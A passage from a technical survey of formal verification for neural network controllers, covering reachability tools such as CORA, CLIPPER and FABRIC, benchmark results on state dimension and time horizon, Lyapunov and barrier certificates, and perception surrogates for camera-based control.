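One bad trajectory is enough to disprove a claim, and simulating a trajectory is nearly as easy with twelve states as with two. CORA, for instance, tries random simulations first and then confirms any violation with a set computation, because ordinary simulations are not sound. The airplane result therefore shows that the tools can detect a faulty controller of this size, but is not evidence that they could prove a good one safe.

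The four-state benchmarks also show that the number of states is a poor predictor of verification effort. The table gives the number of pieces and the run time for two tools in the 2026 competition.

| Benchmark | States | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 640 pieces, 135 s | not verified |
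| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 25 pieces, 22 s | no split reported, 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 225 pieces, 67 s | 72 pieces, 825 s |
| Cart on a spring, staying within limits | 4 | 12 pieces, 3 s | 240 pieces, 66 s |

The two networks for the obstacle benchmark are the same size, but training the robust one on sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. No tool has yet solved another four-state problem, in which a spacecraft approaches a docking target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance.

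### CLIPPER: splitting the whole loop

Open-loop tools cope with large networks by combining linear bounds with selective splitting, a method known as branch and bound. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, extends this method to the network and the physics together. It works as follows:

1. It lays out the loop as one long computation. A horizon of 50 steps becomes 50 copies of the network and of the equations of motion, each feeding the next.
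2. It encloses the dynamics. For a nonlinear term such as speed times the cosine of the heading, it computes lower and upper bounds at the points of a grid. It then lays one flat surface below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper ones. These surfaces are valid at any slope, so the tool can adjust the slopes to bring them closer together.
3. It propagates bounds. The flat surfaces have the same form as linear bounds on a neuron, so a single calculation can pass through the physics and the network. A quick pass first puts a box around the state at each step. If a box is too loose, a slower pass expresses that state in terms of the initial one, which preserves the dependence between steps.
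4. It splits. When the bounds don't settle the claim and no counterexample turns up, the tool can halve the range of a state at any time step or the input range of any neuron. It uses gradients to estimate which split would tighten the bound most, makes that split and repeats the calculation.

Splitting sets partway through the horizon is new, because open-loop tools can split only the input or the neurons. With 96 pieces in both cases, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than when only the initial set was split.

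Akinwande and colleagues say that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances, more than any other tool in their comparison. Six of the ten are proofs. In the other four, the claim is false, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed a reachable set, which helps compare speed and precision but doesn't prove safety. One of those four is the 12-state airplane, which CLIPPER solved in 14.6 seconds and CORA could not handle, so 12 states alone are not too many for CLIPPER's method. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and the spacecraft.

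Its main weakness is that it reports the state at each step as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the true set rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns, the box has to grow to contain it. CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests. On a benchmark with a steered vehicle and a 500-neuron controller, only 7 neurons could be either on or off within the first computed sets, and the rest were effectively linear. Most of the error came from the equations of motion, which are a bigger obstacle than the network for controllers this small.

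### Why discrete-time and continuous-time results differ

CORA proved the quadrotor claim in the competition but failed on it in the CLIPPER comparison, where every other tool that could attempt it also failed. The competition used equations in which the drone moves continuously between commands. For the comparison, Akinwande and colleagues instead used Euler steps, which hold each quantity's rate of change constant for an interval and then update it. They don't explain why this version is harder for CORA.

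For some benchmarks, replacing continuous motion with Euler steps makes a true claim false. In one, a controller steers a cart on a spring by rotating a weight inside it, and the claim is that the cart reaches a target region within 5 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for continuous motion with two different controllers, but it fails with both in Euler steps of half a second. Without control, the real cart would swing with constant amplitude, but each Euler step multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12. After ten steps, the swing is about three times as large as it should be. The cart misses the target because the Euler approximation adds energy to its motion.

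This effect also casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six proofs, which claims that the same cart with a third controller keeps every state between −2 and 2. The paper's appendix gives Euler steps of one second, a starting position x of at least 0.6 and a starting velocity v of at most −0.6. By hand calculation, the position after three steps is at most 2(v − x) + 0.3, which is −2.1 or lower whatever the controller does, so the claim as written is false. Four other tools in the comparison reported proving the same claim, so the shared test set-up most likely used finer steps than the appendix states.

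A discrete-time proof can still be useful for a machine that moves continuously, but it needs two additions. Xie and Alanwar explain that these are a bound on the gap between the step formula and the true motion, and a bound on what happens between steps. Their own proofs are also about discrete steps, though they use a much more accurate formula than Euler's.

### Network size and architecture

Sasaki and colleagues describe the competition's networks as fairly simple. Each has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Each also has at most six outputs, except in an aircraft advisory system that chooses among nine scores. The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 weights and biases. OpenVLA, the robot model from the previous section, has 7 billion, about 750,000 times as many.

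Open-loop tools can handle much larger networks, but they only have to bound one evaluation of the network. The quadrotor's controller makes 50 decisions, so a closed-loop tool has to bound the equivalent of 9,600 hidden neurons, as well as the physics between decisions.

Architecture is a separate problem. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, often with piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLUs, while leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. A transformer computes a weight for each part of its input and then multiplies that part by its weight. Both factors depend on the input, so a tool that bounds them separately ignores the dependence between them, as in the halving example. The weights come from the softmax function, for which sound linear bounds exist. Xie and Alanwar offer what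 they believe is the first polynomial treatment.

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions by running a network many times. A proof about even the robot's first move would have to cover every pass and every possible noise value. Researchers have begun to compute reachable sets for some of these architectures, but none of the 12 competition benchmarks includes one.

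Separating fast control from slower reasoning can avoid part of this difficulty, because the fast part can be small even when the slow part is a large network. Shen and Chou use such a division, in which a planner issues a sequence of targets and a neural controller follows them. A proof about the controller would still have to cover every target the planner might send, and it could not show that the targets were sensible. But the controller would be small enough for today's tools to handle.

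### Whether twelve states are enough

Twelve states are enough to describe the motion of a rigid body, and a real drone's airframe is close to one. The competition's quadrotor model therefore already has as many states as the airframe needs, and CORA verified it in only half a minute. The model differs from a real drone mainly in leaving out wind, motor lag and nearby aircraft. It also starts exactly level and without rotation, so only six of its twelve states are initially uncertain.

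The counterargument is that modelling most of these omitted effects would add dimensions. Giving each of four motors a lag adds four states. Wind that can change along three axes at every step adds 150 unknown quantities over the 50 steps, even if it adds no states. Another aircraft needs at least six states for its position and velocity. A car on a flat road needs about four, so a junction with ten other cars has more than 40, not counting pedestrians. If a tool has to split even a few of these dimensions, the amount of computation multiplies again.

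Researchers can analyze systems with more states if they accept coarser sets or weaker guarantees. Shen and Chou's 72-dimensional evaluations use a coarser description of each set. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) covers a twelve-state quadcopter for 200 steps and a simulated swimmer with 28 states, but its guarantees are statistical.

For a single drone, the first argument is stronger. The gap between verified controllers and fielded drones comes more from wind, actuators, other agents and the size of the controller's network than from the number of states. For a car in traffic, the number of states is still an obstacle, because the other road users are part of the system and their number keeps changing.

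## Time horizon

CORA's proof about the twelve-state quadrotor covers 5 seconds of flight, in which the network makes 50 decisions. In the 2026 competition, 11 of the 12 benchmarks end after 10 to 50 decisions (the horizon divided by the control period), and their horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The remaining benchmark requires 500 decisions in 10 seconds, and no tool verified it as specified.

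### Why errors build up

The earlier halving example can be written as the control loop x′ = x + 0.5u with u = −x, where x is the state, u is the command and x′ is the next state. Starting from the interval [−1, 1], the true set of states halves in width at every step, but the computed set grows by half at every step if a tool bounds u separately from x.

| Steps | True half-width | Command bounded separately | Link kept, error of 0.01 per step |
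|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.021 |
| 50 | less than 10^−15 | 637 million | 0.020 |

The last column shows a tool that keeps the link between state and command but adds a small error at each step, for example by replacing the set with a simpler shape. Each step changes the half-width w to 0.5w + 0.01, so w settles at 0.02. Old errors shrink along with the set, so a longer horizon takes more time to compute but reduces precision very little.

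More generally, if at each step the loop multiplies distances by c and the tool adds an error e, the half-width settles at e/(1 − c). This is small when the controller pulls the state in strongly between decisions, and large when c is close to 1, which happens when the controller acts many times a second and each command changes the state only slightly. If c is 1 or more, the errors grow without limit, even for a tool that keeps the link.

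### Analysing several steps at once

The polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models described earlier keep the link between state and command. A tool that uses boxes can also keep it within a single step, by bounding the network and the physics in one calculation, but it loses the dependence between state variables whenever it puts the result into a new box. Suppose a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, so that the square is back where it began after eight steps. If the sides of each box are parallel to the axes, each new box has to be √2 times as wide as the last to contain it after rotation, so the eighth box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

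In their paper on the FABRIC strategy, Akinwande and colleagues call this box-by-box method "concrete" and contrast it with a "symbolic" method. Like CLIPPER, the symbolic method treats several steps, say ten, as one long computation. An optimisation solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable after the tenth step. Because no box replaces the set between steps, the square would come back at its true size.

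The drawback is the size of the optimisation problem. The solver has to consider whether each ReLU neuron is on or off at each step, so ten steps with a 500-neuron controller can involve up to 5,000 such choices. Akinwande and colleagues compromise by first running the concrete method to narrow the range of each variable, then applying the symbolic method to blocks of at most ten steps.

Splitting the initial set helps only modestly with long horizons. In the halving example, suppose [−1, 1] is split into 100 equal pieces. If the tool still bounds the command separately, each piece grows by half at every step and is as wide as the original interval after about 11 steps. Another 11 steps would require 10,000 pieces.

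### FABRIC: working from both ends

FABRIC shortens the forward analysis by also working backwards from the end. To prove that a vehicle avoids an unsafe region for 50 steps, FABRIC computes forward sets for the first 47 steps and a backward set containing every state from which the vehicle might enter the unsafe region in the last three. The vehicle is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe region and the forward set at step 47 does not touch the backward set. To prove that the vehicle reaches a goal, the backward set must contain only states from which the vehicle is certain to reach it, and the forward set must fit inside the backward set.

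Backward analysis is harder because the solver starts without good bounds on where the vehicle could have come from. Akinwande and colleagues compute a first backward set from the whole operating domain, then repeat the computation with that set as the new domain. On a six-state model of a rotating body, their method ran faster than an earlier tool and produced a set more than 2,900 times smaller in volume.

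The next table gives their run times in seconds for the largest of the three networks they trained for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Steered vehicle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Rotating body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

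Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a run for each. For the steered vehicle, the two FABRIC runs together still took only about a quarter as long as forward analysis. Replacing three of the 50 forward steps was enough to save this much time, which suggests that the last few steps had been by far the slowest. For the cart, the backward analysis added more time than it saved, and for the rotating body the two FABRIC runs together took twice as long as forward analysis. So FABRIC can make a 50-step proof much faster, but these tests don't show that it makes a 500-step proof possible. Akinwande and colleagues also leave open how to choose the point where the two analyses meet.

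### CartPole and spacecraft docking

The benchmark with 500 decisions is CartPole, which has only four state variables. A cart on a rail has to balance a pole, and the network commands the cart 50 times a second. The cart starts within 0.1 metres of the middle of the rail, with the pole within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. The network has to bring the position, the angle and the rotation rate to within 0.001 of zero by 8 seconds and keep them there until 10 seconds.

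CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only with every starting range cut to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full set would take at least 81 pieces of that size, or about five hours if the pieces further from the centre were no harder to verify. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and the other two tools have no reported result.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the approximations looser. If the loop multiplies a deviation by c at each step and the tool adds an error e each time, the accumulated error settles at roughly e/(1 − c). Shrinking a deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 at an even rate over 400 steps requires a c of about 0.989. The accumulated error then settles at about 87 times e, so e has to be smaller than about 0.00001 to meet the specification. If the network made a decision only every half second, the same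 contraction would take 16 steps, and the accumulated error would settle at four times e.

The docking benchmark also has four states, but its network makes only one decision a second, for 40 seconds. A spacecraft approaching a target must stay below a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target in metres. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown" when checking whether it does.

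The nonlinear speed limit that Sasaki and colleagues blame is probably only part of the explanation. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", which a nonlinear specification cannot cause. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. In the worst case, the spacecraft starts 99 metres away at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which widened the margin to about 0.2 metres per second.

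Even a complete proof would not cover a docking, because the benchmark stops after 40 seconds and a spacecraft that obeys the limit needs at least 5.7 minutes to travel the 99 metres.

### How certificates remove the time limit

A certificate is a function of the system's state with properties that, once checked, imply stability or safety with no time limit. The verifier checks conditions on a single step or instant instead of computing a long sequence of reachable sets.

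A Lyapunov function V proves stability and behaves somewhat like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the state where the robot should settle, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For a loop that moves in steps, decreasing means V(g(x)) < V(x), where g is the closed-loop map. For continuous motion with ẋ = f(x), it means ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where the left side is the rate of change of V. In the halving example, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because one step turns x² into 0.25x². This holds for every x, and therefore at every later step, so the proof needs no chain of approximations in which errors could build up.

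A barrier function B proves that a robot stays safe without requiring it to settle anywhere. B must be zero or negative in every initial state and positive in every unsafe one, and no state with B(x) ≤ 0 may lead to one where B is positive. A robot that starts where B is zero or negative can then never reach an unsafe state. In the halving example, B(x) = |x| − 1 proves that a state that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it.

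Researchers must first find a certificate function, and there is no general method for finding one. They often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. The verifier then has to check the conditions everywhere in a region, whereas reachability analysis only has to follow the states reached from the initial set. Certificates therefore remove the difficulty of a long horizon but make a large number of states harder to handle.

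The region that a Lyapunov function V covers is also easy to overestimate. If a tool checks the conditions inside a box, a trajectory that starts in the box may still leave it, and the proof then no longer applies. The safe region is a set of states around the target where V is below some level, provided the whole set lies inside the box. Because V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts in this set stays in it.

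### Lyapunov proofs in 2026

Open-loop tools can check a certificate's conditions if the physics is written as part of the network, because those conditions concern only one step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two benchmarks of this kind in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

One benchmark concerns a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six states. Its real equations contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate them. In each of the 80 instances, a tool must verify the Lyapunov conditions for the states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two randomly chosen levels. The time limits average about 27 seconds per instance.

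A proof on this benchmark applies to the substitute network. Extending it to the original equations would need a bound on the difference between the two, which the benchmark doesn't require. The randomly chosen rings also may not cover the whole region around the target, so solving all 80 instances would not necessarily prove stability throughout that region.

The other benchmark, Cersyve, uses barrier-type certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. For every state in a bounded space, a tool has to show that the certificate accepts only states that satisfy the safety constraint and that the system cannot leave the accepted set. The benchmark has 12 instances, with a combined time limit of about 18 minutes.

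Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, avoid the substitute and certify the exact equations of motion. Their tool, published in November 2026, trains a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each of them. Hyperlyve lists all the regions and checks them in parallel:

- A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners of a region is enough to show that it is positive throughout.
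- The slope of V is constant within a region, so the decrease condition is nonlinear only because of the equations of motion and the controller. The tool bounds these and splits the region where the bounds are too loose.
- A region that fails either test supplies a counterexample for the next round of training.

The times below cover all the rounds of training and checking.

| System | States | Neural controller | Regions | Seconds |
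|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 37 | 11 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | none | 107 | 77 |

The ten-state result has little bearing on robots, since the epidemic model has no controller. The largest case with a learned controller is the four-state arm. One check of its finished certificate took 143 seconds. The two highest-ranked tools from VNN-COMP 2026 did not finish the same check within an hour, even with a powerful graphics processor. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking these certificates is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

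The arm's guarantee without a time limit applies only to states where V is below a fixed level. These states form a smaller set inside the box that Yarbrough and colleagues describe as certified, which covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target position and rotation rates within about 0.39 radians per second. The guarantee can't cover the whole box because an arm that starts at the largest permitted angle and is moving outwards leaves the box immediately.

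Hyperlyve also leaves out the region within 10^−6 of the target, where rounding errors make the check unreliable. This hardly matters for a physical arm, and competing tools leave out a much larger region. A more important limitation is that Hyperlyve, like immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously, while a real controller holds each command until the next one.

### One long proof or many short ones

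At 100 kilometres per hour, a 10-kilometre delivery flight takes 6 minutes. A controller that makes ten decisions a second, like the one in the quadrotor benchmark, would make 3,600 decisions in that time, 72 times as many as CORA's proof covers. A 20-minute taxi ride at the same rate involves 12,000 decisions, 240 times as many as the cruise control theorem covers. If a mission needed one unbroken reachability proof, today's tools would fall far short of providing it.

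A series of short proofs can also cover a mission if each one ends inside the initial set of the next. CartPole nearly achieves this with a single proof. CORA's reduced initial set allows positions within 0.04 metres of the middle, and ten seconds later the cart is within 0.001 metres. The angle and rotation rate also end well inside their starting ranges. The specification does not limit the cart's final speed, but if that also ended within its starting range of 0.02 metres per second, the final state would be a valid starting state and the ten-second proof would apply repeatedly without limit.

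The quadrotor proof is harder to extend. It covers a climb that starts with the drone exactly level and near altitude zero, and ends with the drone about a metre up, possibly tilted and drifting sideways. A proof about hovering would then have to start from every position, speed and tilt in which the climb could end. Engineers would therefore need to bound all twelve states at the end of each phase, whereas the benchmark bounds only the altitude. A Lyapunov certificate would be a natural choice for the hover, since the drone is supposed to settle at one point.

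A taxi has no such point to settle at, and nobody can list in advance the traffic it will meet. But a proof doesn't have to cover the whole ride if it always ends with the car somewhere it can safely stay, such as stopped at the side of the road but not in the middle of a junction. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3 seconds to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 6 seconds from 108. Tools can already handle horizons close to these for simple models. The car would have to renew the proof while driving, before the previous one ran out.

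The time horizon is therefore a smaller obstacle than it appears from comparing 5 seconds with 20 minutes. It is harder to make a drone's flight phases fit together in every state variable, with allowance for wind, or to ensure that a taxi can always reach a safe stop. Whether the taxi can do so depends on what its sensors can detect and what other road users do.

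## Perception coverage

The proofs described so far assume that the controller receives the true state, or exact quantities calculated from it. A machine in service must estimate its surroundings from camera images and other sensor data. A proof that includes this step must account for every measurement the sensors could produce in each state, and no equation gives those measurements for a camera.

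With a camera h in the loop, the next state is f(x, π(h(x, e))) instead of f(x, π(x)), where e stands for conditions such as light and weather. Engineers have a model of the physics f and know every weight in the network π, but h depends on everything in view. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that should recognise a car 5 metres ahead. A proof would have to cover all images of a car at that distance, with every make of car in every light against every background, and nobody can define that set mathematically.

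Researchers therefore replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model g(x, z) that produces an image from the state x and extra inputs z, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. A tool can check that the network recognises the car in every image g can produce, but the theorem then covers only those images. It also holds for the real camera if, in each state, every command the controller would issue on a real image is one it could also issue on some image from g. This is a weaker requirement than matching the images, but someone still has to show that it is met.

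Open-loop tools usually let every pixel of a given image vary by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Allowing enough variation to cover such a change would make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

### The taxiing aircraft and the braking car

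Two test cases recur in this work. The figures below are from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), by the team behind CLIPPER.

| | Aircraft taxiing | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance from the centreline, heading error | distance to an obstacle, speed |
| Initial set | within 10 m and 10° | 0 to 60 m, 0 to 30 m/s |
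| Image | 8 × 16 pixels, grey | 32 × 32 pixels, grey or colour |
| Numbers per image | 128 | 1,024 or 3,072 |
| Time horizon | 16 s | 11.9 s |
| Decisions | 1 per second | 20 per second |
| Claim | stays within 10 m of the centreline | stops before the obstacle |

In the taxiing case, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. Shrinking the original colour images from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 grey pixels cut the input from 216,000 numbers to 128, which made verification feasible. In the braking case, one network estimates the distance to the obstacle, and a second network computes a braking command from that estimate and the car's true speed.

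Both cases have only two state variables, while the quadrotor that CORA verified without a camera has twelve. No proof in the literature combines the largest state dimension with the most realistic perception.

### Geometric models

In a simple scene, geometry can supply the missing equation. Estornell and colleagues split an image into its objects, such as a cart and the pole on top of it, and mark which pixels belong to each. The state determines how far each object moves and rotates. Their tool converts a range of pole angles into a range of rotations, then calculates upper and lower bounds on every pixel over that range. It then lays the objects back over the background and passes the bounds to the controller.

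The result is sound, because the bounds contain every image the renderer could draw for those states. On three simulated tasks, the method handled comparatively large colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding one such image took 4 to 26 seconds, 7 to 36 times as long as for an image with a hundredth of the pixels. But the sets of reachable states widened within a few steps, and tended to widen faster for controllers that used larger images.

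Geometric models require someone to list the objects in advance and describe how each one moves. This is possible for a pole on a cart or the markings on a runway, but not for a street. Lidar suits these models better than cameras because each ray measures the distance to a surface. However, a verified racing car could use only about 40 of its lidar's 1,081 rays.

### Generative adversarial networks

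A generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn to generate images of a scene that nobody knows how to model explicitly. A generator network produces images from the state and some random numbers, while a discriminator network, trained against it, learns to distinguish those images from camera images. Katz and colleagues first used a GAN as a perception surrogate in 2022, for the taxiing aircraft. Joining the trained generator to the controller gives a single network that maps a state to a command and that existing tools can analyse.

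However, nobody knows which conditions the proof covers. The random numbers, called latents, have no physical meaning, so a range of them doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or light. The proof still requires a range. In the braking case, the generator is designed to take four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, but Cai and colleagues restrict each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so together about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance.

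Even with so little variation, verification was hard. Like Katz's team, Cai and colleagues divide the states into a grid of cells and round every computed set up to whole cells. In the braking case, each cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but rounding after every decision lets the computed set advance a whole cell each time. The set therefore reaches an obstacle 60 metres away in about 5 seconds, and with this method they could not prove a single cell safe.

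Their remedy was to join several control steps into one large network and round only at the end. With two steps joined, the method proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and with three it proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, which left 38.7% of the cells undecided. Halving the control rate to 10 decisions per second cut the undecided share to 7.4%, because the method rounded less often. The car drove slightly worse at that rate, with 1.7% more unsafe cells.

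For the taxiing aircraft, the computed sets shrink towards the centreline and then stop changing, so the guarantee has no time limit. The final set had 661 cells with Katz's method and 240 when Cai and colleagues joined two steps.

### Deterministic world models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a machine would observe in its environment. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) uses one without latent variables, which generates a single 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image for each state.

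The researchers train the image-generating model to reproduce the parts of the image that matter to the controller. To find these parts, they cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the controller's command changes. Training also penalises differences between the controller's commands on real and generated images, because a proof carries over from generated images to real ones when those commands match. When the researchers gave this penalty too much weight, the images became several times less accurate and the match between commands hardly improved, so the model was fitting one controller instead of the camera.

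On four small benchmarks, each 20 steps long, this model matched the simulated camera more closely than a GAN did. The tool's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower because the model had no latent variables to account for.

Perception caused most of the remaining imprecision. The surrogate and the controller together contributed 67% to 78% of the excess width of the computed sets, and the equations of motion contributed the rest. The equations of motion were the main source of error for CLIPPER's small controllers, which received the true state.

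Geng and colleagues drop latent variables, so their model produces only one image for each state. The proof covers only one lighting condition, and they expect the model to perform poorly with large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds.

### Stochastic world models

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues restored the variation but gave each latent a physical meaning. Their colour braking model has one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. A proof over that whole range covers conditions that an engineer can understand and check.

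The model turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 map, then enlarges it in three stages to 32 × 32. The latent acts only near the end, where it rescales and shifts the brightness of whole layers of the image, so the state controls the geometry of the scene and the sun controls its appearance. Standard tools can already bound nearly all the operations, and the remaining one, a product of two bounded quantities, has a well-known relaxation. The network has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute.

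The world model also produces better images than a GAN with 3.86 million parameters. It scored 0.823 for structural similarity on unseen frames (1 means identical), and the GAN scored 0.489. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's latents were fixed at the middle of their range.

The tool lets the latent change freely at every step, so the proof covers even a sun whose position changes arbitrarily twenty times a second. This makes the claim harder to prove but no less valid. A more serious limit is that the proof covers only conditions represented by a latent. Rain, glare from a wet road or a different obstacle would each need another latent and training images labelled with its value. A simulator supplies these labels automatically, but on a real street someone has to measure them.

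### The braking results

Akinwande and colleagues applied the same verification procedure to two versions of the braking case. For each cell, it first simulates 5,000 random starts to look for a crash. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards, splits the cell where the bounds are too loose, and finally works backwards from the obstacle.

| Surrogate | Verified by | GPU-hours | Safe | Falsified | Undecided |
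|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 374 (at 10 decisions a second) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Every cell in the grey case is now decided, including the 38% that had been open. Those cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. The run times in the first two rows are not comparable, because Cai and colleagues give 374 hours for a controller that makes 10 decisions a second, while the cell counts are for one that makes 20.

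In colour, the procedure has decided just over 80% of the cells, and the researchers have yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 that remain. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. That is five months on one GPU, or a day and a half on a hundred, since the cells can be analysed independently. A company could do this for each new version of its software. Adding more state variables would be harder. Including the car's position in its lane, with another 100 divisions, would multiply the number of cells by 100 and increase the computing time for the grey case to roughly 100,000 GPU-hours.

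The complete result uses the less realistic camera model, the GAN that Cai and colleagues released, which scored only 0.449 for structural similarity. It also keeps the latents within the same tiny range. The colour result has a more faithful surrogate and covers a meaningful range of light, but nearly a fifth of its cells are still open.

### What a falsified cell means

A cell is falsified if the simulations found at least one start in it that leads to a crash. Akinwande and colleagues recalculate the crash at higher numerical precision and mark the whole cell unsafe, even though other starts in it may be safe. The cells marked safe therefore contain no known failures. The crash happens in the surrogate system, and the real camera might never produce the images that cause it.

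The car's limited braking, rather than the network, appears to explain most of the 3,464 falsified cells. In the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By hand calculation, about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain starts from which no controller could avoid the obstacle. A better controller might have prevented the failure in only about 150 of the falsified cells.

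In about 3,770 of the safe cells, the car would stop in time without braking, so they would be safe with any controller. The outcome depends on the network in the remaining 2,900 or so, and the grey proof covers about 95% of these, which is a substantial result about the network. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the number in which the car needs no controller.

### Why attention layers cost more

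The original colour benchmark estimates distance with a network that contains attention layers, the building block of transformers. Verification tools have no efficient way to tightly bound the products inside these layers, so they have to split the problem into more pieces and decide fewer cells per hour. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

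To measure the difference, they gave each of three distance estimators 10 GPU-hours on the colour world model:

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

At similar size and accuracy, attention halved the number of successful proofs. The full-size version was more than twice as accurate as the others, so the network an engineer would prefer for driving is the hardest to verify. But Cai and colleagues had already verified most of a colour case with attention layers at 10 decisions a second, with a GAN simulating the camera. They proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided, using about 3,600 GPU-hours.

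### From the surrogate to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and Cai and colleagues and Geng and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their surrogate on frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, so it approximates simulated images that themselves only approximate what a real car's camera would record.

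Better image scores do not close this gap, because they are averages over a sample of frames and a proof has to hold for every frame. A surrogate could score well and still leave out frames where low sun behind an obstacle makes the real network misjudge the distance. Geng and colleagues suggest measuring how far the surrogate loop drifts from the real one and bounding the difference statistically. They have not done this yet, and it would give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

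Surrogates may be more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a controller crashes in a surrogate, engineers can try to reproduce that situation with the real camera, and one real crash confirms the fault. Akinwande and colleagues cite work showing that failures found in world models also occur on real robots. Real driving can't confirm a proof of safety in the same way, because no number of uneventful drives shows that the surrogate left nothing out.

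### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an assumed bound on the error of the perception system's estimates. Proving that the controller is safe for any error within the bound doesn't require a model of the images. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop and its distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. If the car brakes fully as soon as the estimate falls to 22 metres, the true distance is still at least 20, and the car stops in time. This argument doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the type of network.

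Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement whenever every estimate lies in M(x).

A tool can prove correctness by computing reachable sets, treating perception error as one more uncertain input. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) presents an early version of this idea. It combines a learned map from images to the state with a bound on the map's errors to form a "virtual sensor". It covers linear systems with known equations.

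Li and colleagues apply contracts to much harder systems, whose perception software they describe as far beyond what verification tools can handle. One is a simulated aircraft with six states that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds landmarks on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. The other is a racing drone with twelve states that flies through gates in a photorealistic simulation.

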